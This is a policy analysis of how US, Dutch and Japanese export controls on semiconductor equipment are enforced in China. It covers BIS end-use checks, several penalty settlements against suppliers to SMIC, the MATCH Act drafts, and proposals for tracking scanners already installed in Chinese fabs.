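When a check was blocked, BIS usually put the company on the Unverified List, which names companies whose legitimacy BIS could not confirm. The consequences are fairly mild. Suppliers cannot use licence exceptions for a listed company and must get a signed statement from it before shipping, but they can still sell it goods that need no licence. The Chinese government could put up with this, especially as the consequences fell on the company.

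On 7 October 2022, the day it released its first China-wide chip controls, BIS also toughened its response to blocked checks. The law firm Akin Gump describes the policy in *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*. If a check has not taken place within 60 days of the request, BIS starts the process of adding the company to the Unverified List. If the host government's lack of cooperation prevents a check for another 60 days, BIS starts the process of moving the company to the much stricter Entity List. A committee from several government departments makes the final decision. A company can therefore lose access to American goods because its government did not cooperate, even if the company was willing to admit the officer.

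BIS added 31 Chinese companies and organisations to the Unverified List the same day, including the NAND maker YMTC, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Within weeks, Chinese companies were contacting BIS officials at the embassy to ask for checks, Che reported in the South China Morning Post. A BIS official was also expected in Wuhan, where YMTC is based, but BIS would not say whether it had checked any particular company.

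BIS completed over 130 checks in China in the year after the announcement. It removed 27 entities from the Unverified List after confirming that they were legitimate, according to the law-firm note *US Commerce Department Adds Dozens of High Tech Chinese Companies to Entity List*. LexBlog reports that the first companies BIS moved to the Entity List under the policy were nine Russian firms. BIS also put YMTC on the Entity List before the end of 2022, but probably on other grounds.

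The timing is strong evidence that the threat worked. China was also lifting pandemic restrictions around then, which must have made travel easier but does not explain why companies began asking for visits in November 2022. Matthew Axelrod, then head of export enforcement, was still praising Chinese cooperation in September 2024, according to The Star's *Senior US official praises China's cooperation on export controls for technology transfers* (2024). Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, had been more cautious in December 2022, saying, "It's not the first time we've seen such a change of attitude" (Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing 'Better' End-Use Checks in China* (2022)).

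The policy works only as long as China believes that BIS will use the Entity List, and by 2026 China had reason to doubt that. In July, Legis1, a site that covers Congress, reported that BIS had added nobody to the list for eight months while Washington and Beijing negotiated over trade. BIS also has a poor record of using the Unverified List. Of the 65 checks related to Russia and Belarus that ended as unverified in fiscal 2023, only eight led to a listing. In one case that did not, the supposed buyer had no premises in Hong Kong and never answered BIS's request for a visit. The officer recommended listing the company, but nobody at headquarters nominated it.

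The threat is also weak against a company with little to lose. SMIC is already on the Entity List, so BIS cannot threaten to add it for refusing a check, and BIS already refuses most of the licences that matter for SMIC's advanced lines. The policy has most influence over mature-node fabs that still buy American machines and parts freely, where a visit is also most likely to reveal something new.

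### No known Dutch or Japanese visits

The Dutch and Japanese governments are not publicly known to send officials to inspect machines in Chinese fabs. Dutch customs audits exporters in the Netherlands, and METI may question the owner of a Japanese machine, but neither practice involves visiting the machine.

American officers do not fill this gap, because BIS selects checks from transactions under the EAR and would not normally check an ASML scanner that US law leaves to Dutch control. An officer checking an American etching machine might notice the scanner next to it, but would need the original buyer's name and the scanner's serial number to know whether it belonged there. The Netherlands could ask a Chinese buyer to accept visits as a condition of a licence, but it would still need MOFCOM's cooperation and has no equivalent of the Entity List to threaten a company with.

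### Exyte and the Beijing fab

The clearest public case of a penalty for transfers inside China involves Exyte Management, a German company based in Stuttgart that designs factories and manages their construction. The case did not begin with a visit. Between March 2021 and March 2022, Exyte's Shanghai affiliate arranged for suppliers in China to deliver 884 items to SMIC's Beijing company, which was building a fab. BIS's *Order Relating to Exyte Management GmbH* lists 13 violations, worth $2,850,030 in total. The table totals the shipments in the order's schedule by type of item.

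| Item | Number | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage sag protectors, which keep equipment running through brief drops in power | 6 | $1,681,736 |
| Exhaust stack flowmeters | 75 | $404,957 |
| Pressure transmitters | 352 | $327,900 |
| Other flowmeters | 450 | $223,430 |
| Programmable logic controller | 1 | $212,007 |

These items are factory equipment for measuring and controlling power, pressure, gas and liquids, not chipmaking machines. All were classified as EAR99, the label for goods that are subject to the EAR but not on the Commerce Control List. Exyte's affiliate could have supplied them to most Chinese factories without a licence, but these deliveries needed one because SMIC Beijing was on the Entity List.

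Exyte's staff in Shanghai knew who the customer was and what it was building, but did not realise that American law could apply when a Chinese distributor delivered goods to a Chinese customer. BIS blamed the company's compliance programme, which did not properly cover such deliveries. Because the distributors made the transfers, BIS charged Exyte with causing, aiding or abetting violations. BIS can bring this charge against a company that arranges a transfer without owning the goods.

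BIS learned of the transfers from Exyte, which discovered them itself, investigated, hired outside lawyers and made a voluntary disclosure. Exyte later admitted the conduct. BIS imposed a $1.5 million penalty on 7 January 2026, almost five years after the first shipment. If Exyte does not pay on time, it can lose its export licences and other privileges.

The legal maximum was much higher, at roughly $8.4 million. For each violation, BIS can impose $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Twice the value was the greater amount for only three of the 13 violations, which accounted for about $4.7 million of the maximum. The other ten accounted for $3.7 million. The law firm Crowell & Moring says that the voluntary disclosure influenced the settlement. The agreement also mentions Exyte's investment in a better compliance programme, but BIS did not publish a calculation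 of how much each factor counted. Another firm, Troutman, stressed that the penalty was still large for violations that involved low-level goods and that Exyte had reported itself.

The case clearly shows that BIS will apply US law to a sale that starts and ends in China. It is much weaker evidence of secret diversion, because nobody disguised the buyer and an officer visiting SMIC Beijing would have found the flowmeters where Exyte's paperwork listed them.

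### Coastal PVA and Applied Materials

Coastal PVA Technology, a small Californian company, makes soft brushes for cleaning wafers. Like Exyte's flowmeters, they are EAR99 goods. According to BIS's *Proposed Charging Letter* (2026), the company made 18 sales, worth about $400,088 in total, to SMIC Beijing and SMIC North between May 2021 and May 2024. Two Chinese distributors handled the sales, but Coastal sometimes shipped directly to the fabs and always knew where the brushes were going. It had no formal export compliance policy, and a senior executive told BIS that the company had not known it needed a licence. It stopped selling to the two fabs when BIS explained the rule.

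BIS's inquiry brought the case to light, though BIS has not published what prompted the inquiry. In April 2026 it imposed a $1.7 million penalty but suspended all of it for a year because of Coastal's limited ability to pay, according to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Settles With Semiconductor Equipment Manufacturer* (2026). If Coastal commits no further violations in that year, it will never have to pay (KPMG, 2026). It must still train its staff, audit its compliance and send BIS the results.

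The Applied Materials case involved exports from the United States through South Korea, not transfers within China, but it shows how BIS treats a large company with an experienced export department. BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* covers 56 shipments or attempted shipments to SMIC between November 2020 and July 2022. The equipment was for ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into a wafer to change its electrical properties. Applied had received an is-informed letter about SMIC and was applying for licences to ship from Massachusetts. While it waited, it moved final assembly to South Korea, wrongly believing that this took the equipment outside US jurisdiction. The day after the letter arrived, a manager had written that "we need to go into hyper drive" on Korea.

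| | Exyte | Coastal PVA | Applied Materials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the goods | $2.85 million | $0.40 million | $126 million |
| Did it know SMIC was the user? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Its mistake about the law | Did not realise that a transfer inside China could need a licence | Did not know that EAR99 goods for SMIC needed a licence | Thought that assembly in Korea removed the need for a licence |
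| How the case came to light | Exyte disclosed it | BIS made an inquiry | BIS investigated |
| Penalty | $1.5 million | $1.7 million, suspended | $252.5 million |
| Penalty as a share of the goods' value | 53% | 425%, but nothing to pay if it complies | 200% |
| First violation to penalty | 4 years 10 months | 4 years 11 months | 5 years 3 months |

Applied paid the maximum fine, twice the value of the goods. BIS also imposed a suspended three-year export ban, which it can activate if Applied fails to pay or to complete two audits. Such a ban would be far worse than the fine for a company that depends on exports from the United States.

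A fourth settlement involved sales closer to SMIC's advanced lines. Solventum, a medical products company in Minnesota, agreed to pay $1.6 million over two charges. Global Sanctions' *US reaches settlement agreement with Solventum over unlawful liqui-cel exports* (2026) reports that one charge was that Solventum had helped to sell and transfer 87 membrane contactors, another EAR99 product, to SMIC South without the necessary licence around the end of 2023. BIS had partly suspended Solventum's licences for SMIC South weeks earlier.

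### Who pays, and when

In these cases BIS penalised American and German companies, and Applied's South Korean subsidiary. The orders against Exyte and Coastal neither name nor fine the Chinese distributors, although Exyte's suppliers handed over the goods. SMIC paid no fine and kept what it had bought. BIS may have had good reasons for this. A local distributor may have known even less about American law than Exyte did, and BIS would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no assets outside China.

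The four cases also don't show that BIS is good at finding hidden transfers. One company reported itself, and the buyer in each case was a well-known chipmaker on a public list. None of the cases involved a fab that resold a machine or used one for a forbidden purpose. BIS may be investigating such cases privately, but it has not announced a comparable penalty.

Enforcement is also slow. BIS generally takes four to five years to investigate and close a case, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General. In that time, a company can build and equip a new fab and start producing chips. A fine may persuade other suppliers to check their customers, but it does not remove the flowmeters already at SMIC Beijing.

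Whether a fine deters a company also depends on how likely the company is to be caught. Suppose a seller makes a profit of 40% on a sale, an invented figure. If the fine is twice the value of the sale, it outweighs the profit on average only when the chance of being caught is above one in five:

40% ÷ 200% = 20%

With a fine of 53% of the value, like Exyte's, the chance of being caught would have to be about three in four. Peters (2026), in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, told Congress that the current maximum was too low to deter violations. He suggested starting at four times the value, which would lower the threshold in this example to one in ten. He also warned that harsher fines could discourage companies from reporting themselves. That risk is serious because the best public case on transfers inside China came from a voluntary disclosure. The calculation leaves out prison,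 bad publicity and the loss of export privileges, so it understates what a company like Applied has at stake. It also overstates the risk to a dealer who will never pay, because it assumes that fines are collected.

### Chinese laws against foreign controls

Western companies can reduce their risk by asking Chinese distributors who will receive the goods. If Coastal had known the rule, the answer would have been enough to stop its sales. Chinese law is making such questions harder to answer, in addition to existing limits on giving data to foreign authorities.

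In 2026 China issued a decree against what it considers unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction by foreign states. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerdsma (2026), told parliament on 15 June that the decree targets foreign measures that, in China's view, break international law and harm its sovereignty, security or development, or the rights of its citizens and organisations. It allows China to take countermeasures, which may themselves apply outside China. China has also announced a list of foreign organisations and individuals that help carry out these foreign measures. Sjoerdsma would not speculate about what the list might mean for Dutch companies.

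US rules on transfers inside China are an obvious target because they regulate sales on Chinese soil, as when BIS requires a licence for one Chinese company to sell a machine to another. China may also object when the Netherlands refuses to let a scanner leave Dutch territory, but it can hardly call that decision extraterritorial. A foreign company that helps to enforce the US requirement, for instance by refusing to install the machine for its new owner, could plausibly end up on the list.

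Beijing has already told Chinese businesses to ignore some US sanctions, which targeted independent oil refineries. Fisher-Owens, a trade lawyer, told Kharon, which researches sanctions risks, that until recently exporters could require a distributor to give its customers' full names. Some distributors will still do so because they value their American or European suppliers, but Fisher-Owens expects the names to become harder to get. A distributor that refuses can now cite Chinese law, whether it fears the authorities or doesn't want to name a particular customer.

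The decree does not appear to forbid end-use checks, and a fab should be safe hosting a visit that MOFCOM has arranged. It can show an American officer one machine on an agreed day, but may hesitate to answer a supplier's emailed question about the same machine. This gives the ministry more control over what foreigners learn.

Foreign companies with staff in China have the hardest choice. After the 2026 order, Exyte's Shanghai affiliate cannot arrange deliveries of American goods to SMIC unless somebody has a US licence. If it refuses a delivery, it applies American law to a transaction between Chinese companies, and China could put it on the new list. If it goes ahead, BIS can fine its parent again, probably with less leniency than in the first settlement. A purely Chinese contractor with no American business could take over the work, since it faces much less pressure from the US government.

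## Country-wide bans, service licences and machine tracking

Controls that depend on the buyer fail when a fab lies about its plans, buys through an unlisted company or changes what it makes. A country-wide control requires a licence for a type of machine no matter who in the country is buying, so a buyer gains nothing by using a false name or a new company. The United States already controls its most sensitive machines this way. In December 2026 Congress was considering whether to add more types and to push the Netherlands and Japan to do the same.

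A country-wide ban on sales works best on machines that have not yet shipped. If no Chinese fab can buy an immersion scanner, nobody has to track where new ones go within China. But Chinese fabs already own many scanners, and for those the rules on transfers and servicing matter more than the ban.

### Which version of the MATCH Act is live

The main proposal, the MATCH Act, began in the US House of Representatives as the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026). Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington State, introduced it on 2 April with ten co-sponsors from both parties. Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, introduced a Senate bill the same month.

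Baumgartner softened the House bill within three weeks. His replacement text, the US House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), gave allies more time to act and licensing officers more discretion. In June he proposed adding a similar text to the annual defence bill, in the US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). By mid-July the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced a version of the MATCH Act, and senators were expected to add it to their own defence bill along with two bills on AI chips, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026).

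| | Bill of 2 April | Text of 16 June |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days |
| One-time extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Applications to supply restricted fabs | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing at restricted fabs | Licence required, with a policy of denial | Licence required |
| Machines covered from the start | All immersion scanners, three other types of equipment, everything already under US country-wide controls and, unless officials remove them, the rest of 3B001, 3B002 and 3B993 | 3B001, 3B002 and one lithography entry from 3B993 |
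| Companies named in the restrictions | Huawei and Hua Hong, plus others by reference to an earlier law | Only by reference to the earlier law |
| Expiry | After five years | After five years |

Neither text is the current version. On 8 December a senior House Republican released the negotiated defence bill, the US House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). It includes the MATCH Act, according to Shepardson and Freifeld's Reuters report, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026). Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, told Reuters that this version was softer than the original. It would still require a ban on using US technology in exports of several critical machines that China can buy now. Negotiators may have changed any of the June clauses,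 so they are useful as a guide to the drafting problems but not to what Congress will pass.

The bill's prospects had looked worse that morning. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, had said the MATCH Act was too broad, might be left out of the defence bill and could slip to 2027. He still expected enough political support for further restrictions of some kind. The defence bill text released later that day included the measure, but Congress could still remove or amend it. As of 9 December, the House had not voted but could do so that week.

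Press reports were unclear even on the deadline for allies. Three days before the release, *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026) still gave it as 150 days, the figure in the original House bill.

### What the June text would control

The June text defines "countrywide controls" as a licence requirement, with a presumption of denial, for exports, re-exports and in-country transfers of specified equipment to any destination in a "country of concern". These countries include China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Iran, North Korea and Russia. The definition also requires a licence for servicing the equipment. The text uses the Export Control Reform Act's definition of in-country transfer.

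These controls would apply to "key chokepoint" equipment. A machine or component qualifies if US officials decide that no country of concern makes a comparable product in high volume. Everything in the 3B001 and 3B002 categories qualifies automatically, as does equipment that meets a lithography entry in 3B993 when one parameter is ignored. This last provision appears intended to cover immersion scanners regardless of their overlay accuracy, and it would include ASML's NXT:1980i. Officials would also have to consider including components such as light sources, optics and the electrostatic chucks that hold a wafer in place, and explain to Congress if they left any of these out.

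The equipment must also be something the United States can bring under the EAR, but this excludes very little. A foreign machine qualifies if it contains a chip that was presumably designed or made with American technology, and practically every modern machine contains one.

Outside the automatic categories, the list would shrink as Chinese toolmakers improved. A general 3B991 etching machine might never be added, because Chinese etching machines are already close to the best foreign ones. In that case, a mature-node fab could still sell its American etching machine to an unlisted neighbour without a licence, as it can today.

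Stricter rules would apply to supplies for "key" facilities. These are fabs in a country of concern that make advanced chips, the facilities of Chinese toolmakers, and the facilities of companies named in an earlier defence law, such as SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, provided US end-user or end-use controls already restricted them on 1 January 2026.

The April bill went much further, covering any facility that Huawei or Hua Hong had ever owned or controlled, any that made chips at their direction, and any run by a company with a joint research agreement with them. It would have covered a sister company such as SwaySure without proof that it made advanced chips, although officials would still have had to show the link to Huawei. Officials would also have had to trace old shareholdings and research contracts across much of the Chinese industry, which may be why the drafters dropped the broader coverage.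 Under the June text, Hua Hong's Fab 6 would be a key facility only once it was "engaged in" advanced production. Lawyers could argue, as they can about the current rule, that a fab still developing its process is not yet engaged in production.

### Licences for service

The June text's definition of servicing includes installation, calibration, repair, software updates, training, troubleshooting and process adjustments, whether done on site or remotely. The equipment maker would need a licence to service any item the bill covers at a key facility, and to service key chokepoint equipment at a mature-node fab.

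The April bill would have ended service at restricted fabs, but the June text could allow some to continue. The June definition of country-wide controls applies a presumption of denial to exports and transfers, but mentions only a licence requirement for service. Under another clause, officials would certify that they and their allies review service applications "under the same standard". That phrase could mean the presumption of denial in the preceding clause, or only that all the governments must use the same test.

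The licence requirement could be more useful for gathering information about mature-node fabs than for restricting them. To keep servicing a 1980i, a toolmaker would presumably have to identify the scanner and the fab, and an officer could compare those details with the original sale. If the scanner had moved from Wuxi to Shanghai, the officer would see it in the application. Governments would then have a current list of every scanner that still depended on its maker for service.

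That benefit depends on how officials issue the licences. ASML has engineers in Chinese fabs every day, and no government could review each visit separately. Officials would be tempted to grant one broad licence for all mature fabs. They would learn little from it unless they required ASML to submit a list of each machine's serial number and building, and to update the list when a machine moved.

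### A deadline for allies

If a law with the June wording took effect on 20 December 2026, American officials would have to begin talks with allied governments at once. By 20 March 2027 they would have to identify the machines and fabs that needed controls. By 17 August, day 240, they would have to certify that every "allied supplier country" had matching controls, or send Congress a list of those that did not. The Commerce Secretary could postpone this deadline once, until 16 October at the latest, if an allied government was taking concrete steps towards matching controls.

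The Netherlands and Japan are the obvious allied suppliers. Germany would probably be another, since the definition of chokepoint equipment includes components and Zeiss, a German company, makes the optics for ASML's scanners.

If any country fell short, the Commerce Secretary would have to extend American controls to that country's machines. The text would allow BIS to claim jurisdiction over the whole machine, remove the exemptions that allied countries now have, or restrict the American components inside. Component restrictions are powerful in lithography because ASML's light-source subsidiary, Cymer, is based in San Diego. BIS could restrict the use of Cymer's lasers in scanners bound for China without first claiming that a Dutch scanner was an American product.

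Part of the timetable is inconsistent. Officials would have to certify in their first annual report, due by day 180, that exports of chokepoint equipment and transfers to key facilities needed a licence, but the regulations to ensure this would not be due until 60 days later. The text is also not to be interpreted as an instruction to adopt controls that allies do not match. This is meant to protect American toolmakers from again being the only ones to lose sales. They could cite it to argue that BIS need not tighten controls on American machines until the Dutch and Japanese governments had acted, although a different clause requires BIS to do so by day 240 regardless.

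The law would expire in December 2031, when a scanner delivered in 2026 would still be fairly new. BIS could probably keep the regulations under its general authority, since the text ends the section without mentioning the rules made under it. But officials would no longer be required to impose controls on a reluctant ally, and a Chinese fab or a foreign government might wait for the law to expire.

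### Resales the June text could miss

For key facilities, the fallback rules would require BIS to prohibit exports and re-exports of all items within the bill's reach from countries without matching controls. The clause does not mention in-country transfers. Read alone, it would stop Tokyo Electron from shipping a machine to SMIC but not stop another Chinese fab from selling SMIC the same machine.

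For key chokepoint equipment, the clause on country-wide controls fills this gap, because its definition explicitly includes in-country transfers. The clause applies to equipment "exported or re-exported from" the country concerned. That wording seems broad enough to cover a scanner that arrived in 2022, although BIS would be wise to state this in its regulations.

For other machines, BIS would have to write the licence requirement itself, because the annual certification to Congress places no duty on fabs in China. BIS would have a reason to write it, since the certification covers in-country transfers of all applicable items to key facilities, and officials could not honestly sign it while such transfers needed no licence. Once BIS had brought a foreign machine under the EAR, its existing rules on advanced production and listed companies could also apply to a resale.

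The table assumes that the maker's government has not adopted matching controls and that BIS has added nothing to what the June text requires.

| Event in China | Result under the June text |
|---|---|
| A 28 nm fab sells its NXT:1980i to SMIC | The fab needs a licence, and BIS presumes refusal |
| A 28 nm fab sells SMIC a Japanese machine that is not chokepoint equipment | The fallback clause does not cover the sale |
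| A fab keeps its 1980i and starts making 7 nm chips | The fab probably needs a licence, but the control applies to transfers "to any destination", which fits badly with a machine that stays put |
| Samsung sells a chokepoint machine from Xi'an to CXMT | Samsung needs a licence |
| Samsung sells the local company that owns the Xi'an fab | The fab loses its exemption, but whether the machines need a licence is unclear |

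Samsung appears in the table because the June text exempts some foreign-owned fabs from country-wide controls. A fab is exempt if it existed when the law took effect and remains owned and operated by a company from outside the countries of concern. Samsung's fab in Xi'an and SK Hynix's in Wuxi would qualify, but a new foreign-owned fab would not. The exemption covers exports to these fabs but not sales by them, so Samsung could not use it to pass a machine to CXMT.

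Selling the whole business is harder to classify. If a Chinese company bought the machines, their end user would change, so the sale would be a transfer. If it bought shares in Samsung's local subsidiary instead, the subsidiary would still own and run the machines, so the sale might not count as a transfer. BIS could argue that the new parent was the real end user. The drafters could have avoided this argument by defining a change of control as an in-country transfer. In both cases, the fab would lose its exemption, so new equipment and service for chokepoint machines would need licences. If the fab made advanced chips, it would also become a key facility. But the buyer would already have a working fab full of foreign machines.

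Controls on resale inside China could end up weaker if allies cooperate than if they refuse. US officials may certify a country whose controls have "the same practical effect" as the American ones, even if its law is different. If the Dutch government refused every licence for new immersion scanners and for parts bound for SMIC, American officials might well accept that as equivalent, and the fallback rules would never apply to Dutch machines. A Chinese fab could then sell its 1980i to SMIC without a transfer licence, since Dutch law does not require one. To prevent this, US officials would have to insist on some Dutch control over resale, such as a condition in the licences for parts. After months of difficult talks, they might be reluctant to hold up an agreement for that.

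Enforcing any of these rules would still depend on someone finding out about the sale. The June text includes no register of machines, no inspections and no duty to report a move. It would require BIS to send is-informed letters to the makers of chokepoint equipment, including makers in China, but not to the fabs that own the machines and would have to apply for transfer licences. Companies could voluntarily share information with US officials in confidence.

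### Supporters and opponents

Supporters of the bill want to stop China from buying elsewhere the equipment that American companies may not sell it. Baumgartner told Reuters that the bill would keep the "world's most advanced microchip manufacturing equipment from being sold to China". Ricketts argues that this is necessary to hold back a self-sufficient Chinese chip industry, 葉 reports. In October 2025, the House Select Committee on the CCP had recommended broader country-wide bans and controls on the components that Chinese toolmakers need. Its chairman, John Moolenaar, co-sponsored the House bill. Three conservative groups, American Compass, Heritage Action and the Foundation for American Innovation, wrote to House leaders in favour of stronger chip controls in the final defence bill.

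The committee's figures on direct Dutch and Japanese sales to restricted companies support this argument better than any evidence of resale does. Matching controls would stop those sales without anyone tracing machines.

The Dutch government formally rejected the bill in November on grounds of sovereignty and economic risk, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* that the government called the bill's reach over ASML's sales unacceptable between partners. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called it "extremely ill-advised and, furthermore, unnecessary", given existing rules and agreements. Trade minister Sjoerdsma left for Washington on 9 December to lobby against it, according to ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026).

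Jetten's claim that the bill is unnecessary is weak on resale, which existing Dutch rules do not cover. The sovereignty objection is stronger, because the fallback rules would let Washington regulate one Chinese company's sale of a Dutch scanner to another if the scanner contained an American component. The European Commission's position is similar to the Dutch one. Trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said that allies must agree export controls through consultation and not have them imposed by one side. A senior European official told reporters that the White House, when challenged, had described the bill as Congress's own initiative. That left European governments with nobody in the administration to negotiate with.

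In October, ASML described US restrictions on DUV sales to China as counterproductive. Estimates of its possible losses vary widely. JPMorgan thought the controls could reduce its 2028 revenue by 10%. The research firm Morningstar put €5–7 billion of Chinese sales at risk, but said demand was strong enough for ASML to redirect most of them to other customers. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) gave a figure of up to $9 billion, close to everything ASML expected to earn in China in 2026. That figure is best read as a worst case in which ASML loses nearly all its sales and service there and finds no other buyers.

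Japanese companies may have as much at stake, since Tokyo Electron earned a larger share of its 2024 revenue from China than ASML did. Nikon and Canon would face the same pressure over lithography. But Tokyo Electron sells many etching and deposition machines, for which China has better substitutes, so US officials might leave more of its products off the chokepoint list.

The bill would hold American toolmakers' foreign competitors to similar limits, and the June text forbids any extension of the deadline that would harm the technology leadership of US companies compared with allied ones. But Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA could lose sales to mature Chinese fabs, which they can still supply fairly freely, if officials added more of their machines to the list.

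Beijing rejects the bill. When senators prepared to add the three chip measures to the defence bill in July, Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, said that arbitrary damage to supply chains "serves no one's interest" (Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Liu also accused the United States of turning trade and technology into weapons. China's 2026 decree on foreign jurisdiction lets it act on this objection, for example by punishing a toolmaker that withdraws service from a Chinese fab because of an American rule.

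### Tracking the machines already in China

Narrower measures would do more to locate the machines that Chinese fabs already own. Congress's December defence bill would take this approach to AI chips by requiring businesses to track them, Shepardson and Freifeld report. A scanner is in some ways easier to track than a chip, because it weighs many tonnes and its owner regularly needs the maker's help. But officials mostly need to know which country an AI chip is in, whereas for a scanner they also need to know which building it is in and what the fab makes with it.

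| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Easiest way to defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Licence condition against resale | Exists: BIS can impose one, and some Japanese certificates require consent | Resell anyway and rely on stored parts |
| Register of serial numbers | Toolmakers keep their own records; no government has announced a shared register | Leave the old address on file |
| Yearly declaration by the owner | No general duty; BIS can require one through a licence | Lie |
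| Location reports from the machine | In use on some metal-cutting machine tools; proposed for AI chips | Disconnect the device |
| Duty on toolmakers to report moves | No general duty | Move the machine without the maker |
| Outside auditors | In use for exporters after some US settlements; no known programme in Chinese fabs | Keep the auditors away from the line |

### Conditions on resale

A useful licence condition would name the machine and its building, and forbid the owner from selling or moving it without the licensing government's consent. The toolmaker would put the same restriction in its contract. If the owner broke it, the government could stop the supply of parts even if it had no power to punish a Chinese company.

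Conditions are easiest to impose on new machines, because they can't be shipped without a licence. The Dutch government attached no conditions to scanners that arrived before it required a licence. But when ASML applies to send a specially designed module for one of these scanners, the government could first require the fab to promise not to move the scanner. Most of the older machines would be covered by such a promise within a few years, as their parts wore out.

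A fab with a large stock of parts could go a long time without signing. The method would also have to cover parts that ASML already keeps in China, or a fab could get a replacement without any new export. It would hardly work for simple machines, whose owners can buy standard parts from other suppliers.

### A register and yearly declarations

A register would record each machine's serial number, model, owner and building. Toolmakers already hold the starting data. ASML has a list of its EUV systems, and a list of its immersion scanners in China would probably have fewer than a thousand entries. Etching, deposition and inspection machines are far more numerous, so it would make sense to start with scanners and the most sensitive 3B001 equipment.

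The register would have to be shared between governments to be of much use. An American officer in a Chinese fab could then check an ASML scanner's serial number against the Dutch entries in a minute. Toolmakers would object to showing foreign officials which machines are in their customers' factories, and chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea might worry that the register would be extended to their own fabs. Limiting it to China would address the chipmakers' worry but break the Dutch principle of neutrality between countries.

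The yearly declaration of location and process that BIS could already require would also keep entries up to date. A company that had secretly sold a scanner would have to repeat its lie every year, and one photograph or parts order from another city could expose it. The declaration is also one of the few cheap measures that deal with a change in how a machine is used.

### Location reports from the machine

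One method proposed for AI chips measures how long a chip takes to answer a signal from a server in a known place. No signal travels faster than light, and in optical fibre it covers about 200,000 km a second, so the reply time sets a maximum distance:

maximum distance = 200,000 km/s × reply time ÷ 2

A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds cannot be more than 1,000 km away, which rules out Shanghai.

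This is far too coarse to show which building a scanner is in. Wuxi and Shanghai are roughly 120 km apart, which adds about 1.2 milliseconds to a round trip, so a server in Wuxi could perhaps distinguish the two cities over a very good connection. For two SMIC buildings 200 metres apart, the difference is two millionths of a second, and ordinary network delays vary by much more than that. Satellite positioning is more precise but works badly inside a cleanroom, and the owner could put the antenna in a different building from the scanner.

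A movement sensor suits a heavy machine better. The machine-tool maker DMG Mori fits some of its products with a device that locks the machine if somebody moves it and keeps it locked until the company has checked the new location. On a scanner, the device could alert the maker instead of locking the machine. A lock would be harder to ignore, but a false alarm could then stop a production line. Chinese customers would also see the lock as a foreign-controlled off switch, which would give them another reason to buy Chinese scanners.

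Makers could build sensors into new machines, but they would need the owner's consent to add one to an installed scanner. They might get it by bundling the sensor with a software upgrade the fab wanted. A skilled owner could still disable the sensor, though a scanner that suddenly stopped reporting would be a reason for a visit. Sensors of this kind would not detect a fab that kept its scanner in place and used it to make 7 nm chips.

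### A duty on toolmakers to report moves

Governments could require toolmakers to report a relocation within, say, ten days of learning about it. ASML, for example, would have to report a machine's serial number and its old and new addresses whenever it sold a relocation service. It would also have to report if an engineer found a machine in an unexpected building or a fab ordered parts for a scanner that was supposed to be somewhere else.

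Toolmakers would lose less business by reporting if the law required it. If the Netherlands, Japan and the United States all imposed the same duty, a Chinese fab could not avoid it by switching from Lam Research to Tokyo Electron. Complying would take little extra work because the companies already record this information for their own use.

Chinese employees would face the greater legal risk. Governments could reduce it by basing the reporting duty on records at headquarters, such as parts orders and service contracts, instead of asking engineers in China to write reports for the US government. Beijing could respond by forbidding fabs from giving toolmakers the addresses. The toolmakers could then refuse to send parts to an unknown location, but they would lose a sale each time.

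An owner can avoid this duty by moving the machine without the maker's help, but that is much harder with a modern scanner than with an old etching machine. The duty would therefore produce the best records for the machines that matter most, and it needs no new technology or inspectors. It looks like the most practical of the measures that do not yet exist.

### Outside auditors

BIS already makes some exporters hire auditors after a violation, as it did with Applied Materials, but those audits cover the exporter's own compliance. Someone auditing the machines would have to enter Chinese fabs and compare serial numbers with a register, and ideally would also examine production records.

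Random selection would make a small team effective. Suppose a register lists 500 scanners, an invented figure, and ten of them have secretly gone to other fabs. Auditors who visit 50 scanners chosen at random have a 10% chance of picking any particular missing one. Their chance of finding at least one is about 65%:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

With 100 visits it rises to about 89%. A fab with weeks of notice could borrow a scanner back, but dismantling and reinstalling it is slow, and the company now using it would have to stop production.

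An auditor would also need access to process recipes and wafer records to find a forbidden use. A fab might accept an engineer from a neutral firm more readily than an American official. But if the fab chose and paid the auditing firm, the firm would have a reason not to investigate thoroughly. If a foreign government paid, the Chinese authorities could treat the firm's staff as spies. Any such programme would need MOFCOM's agreement. The ministry might agree for mature-node fabs that want to keep buying foreign machines, but it has no reason to let auditors into SMIC's 7 nm lines.
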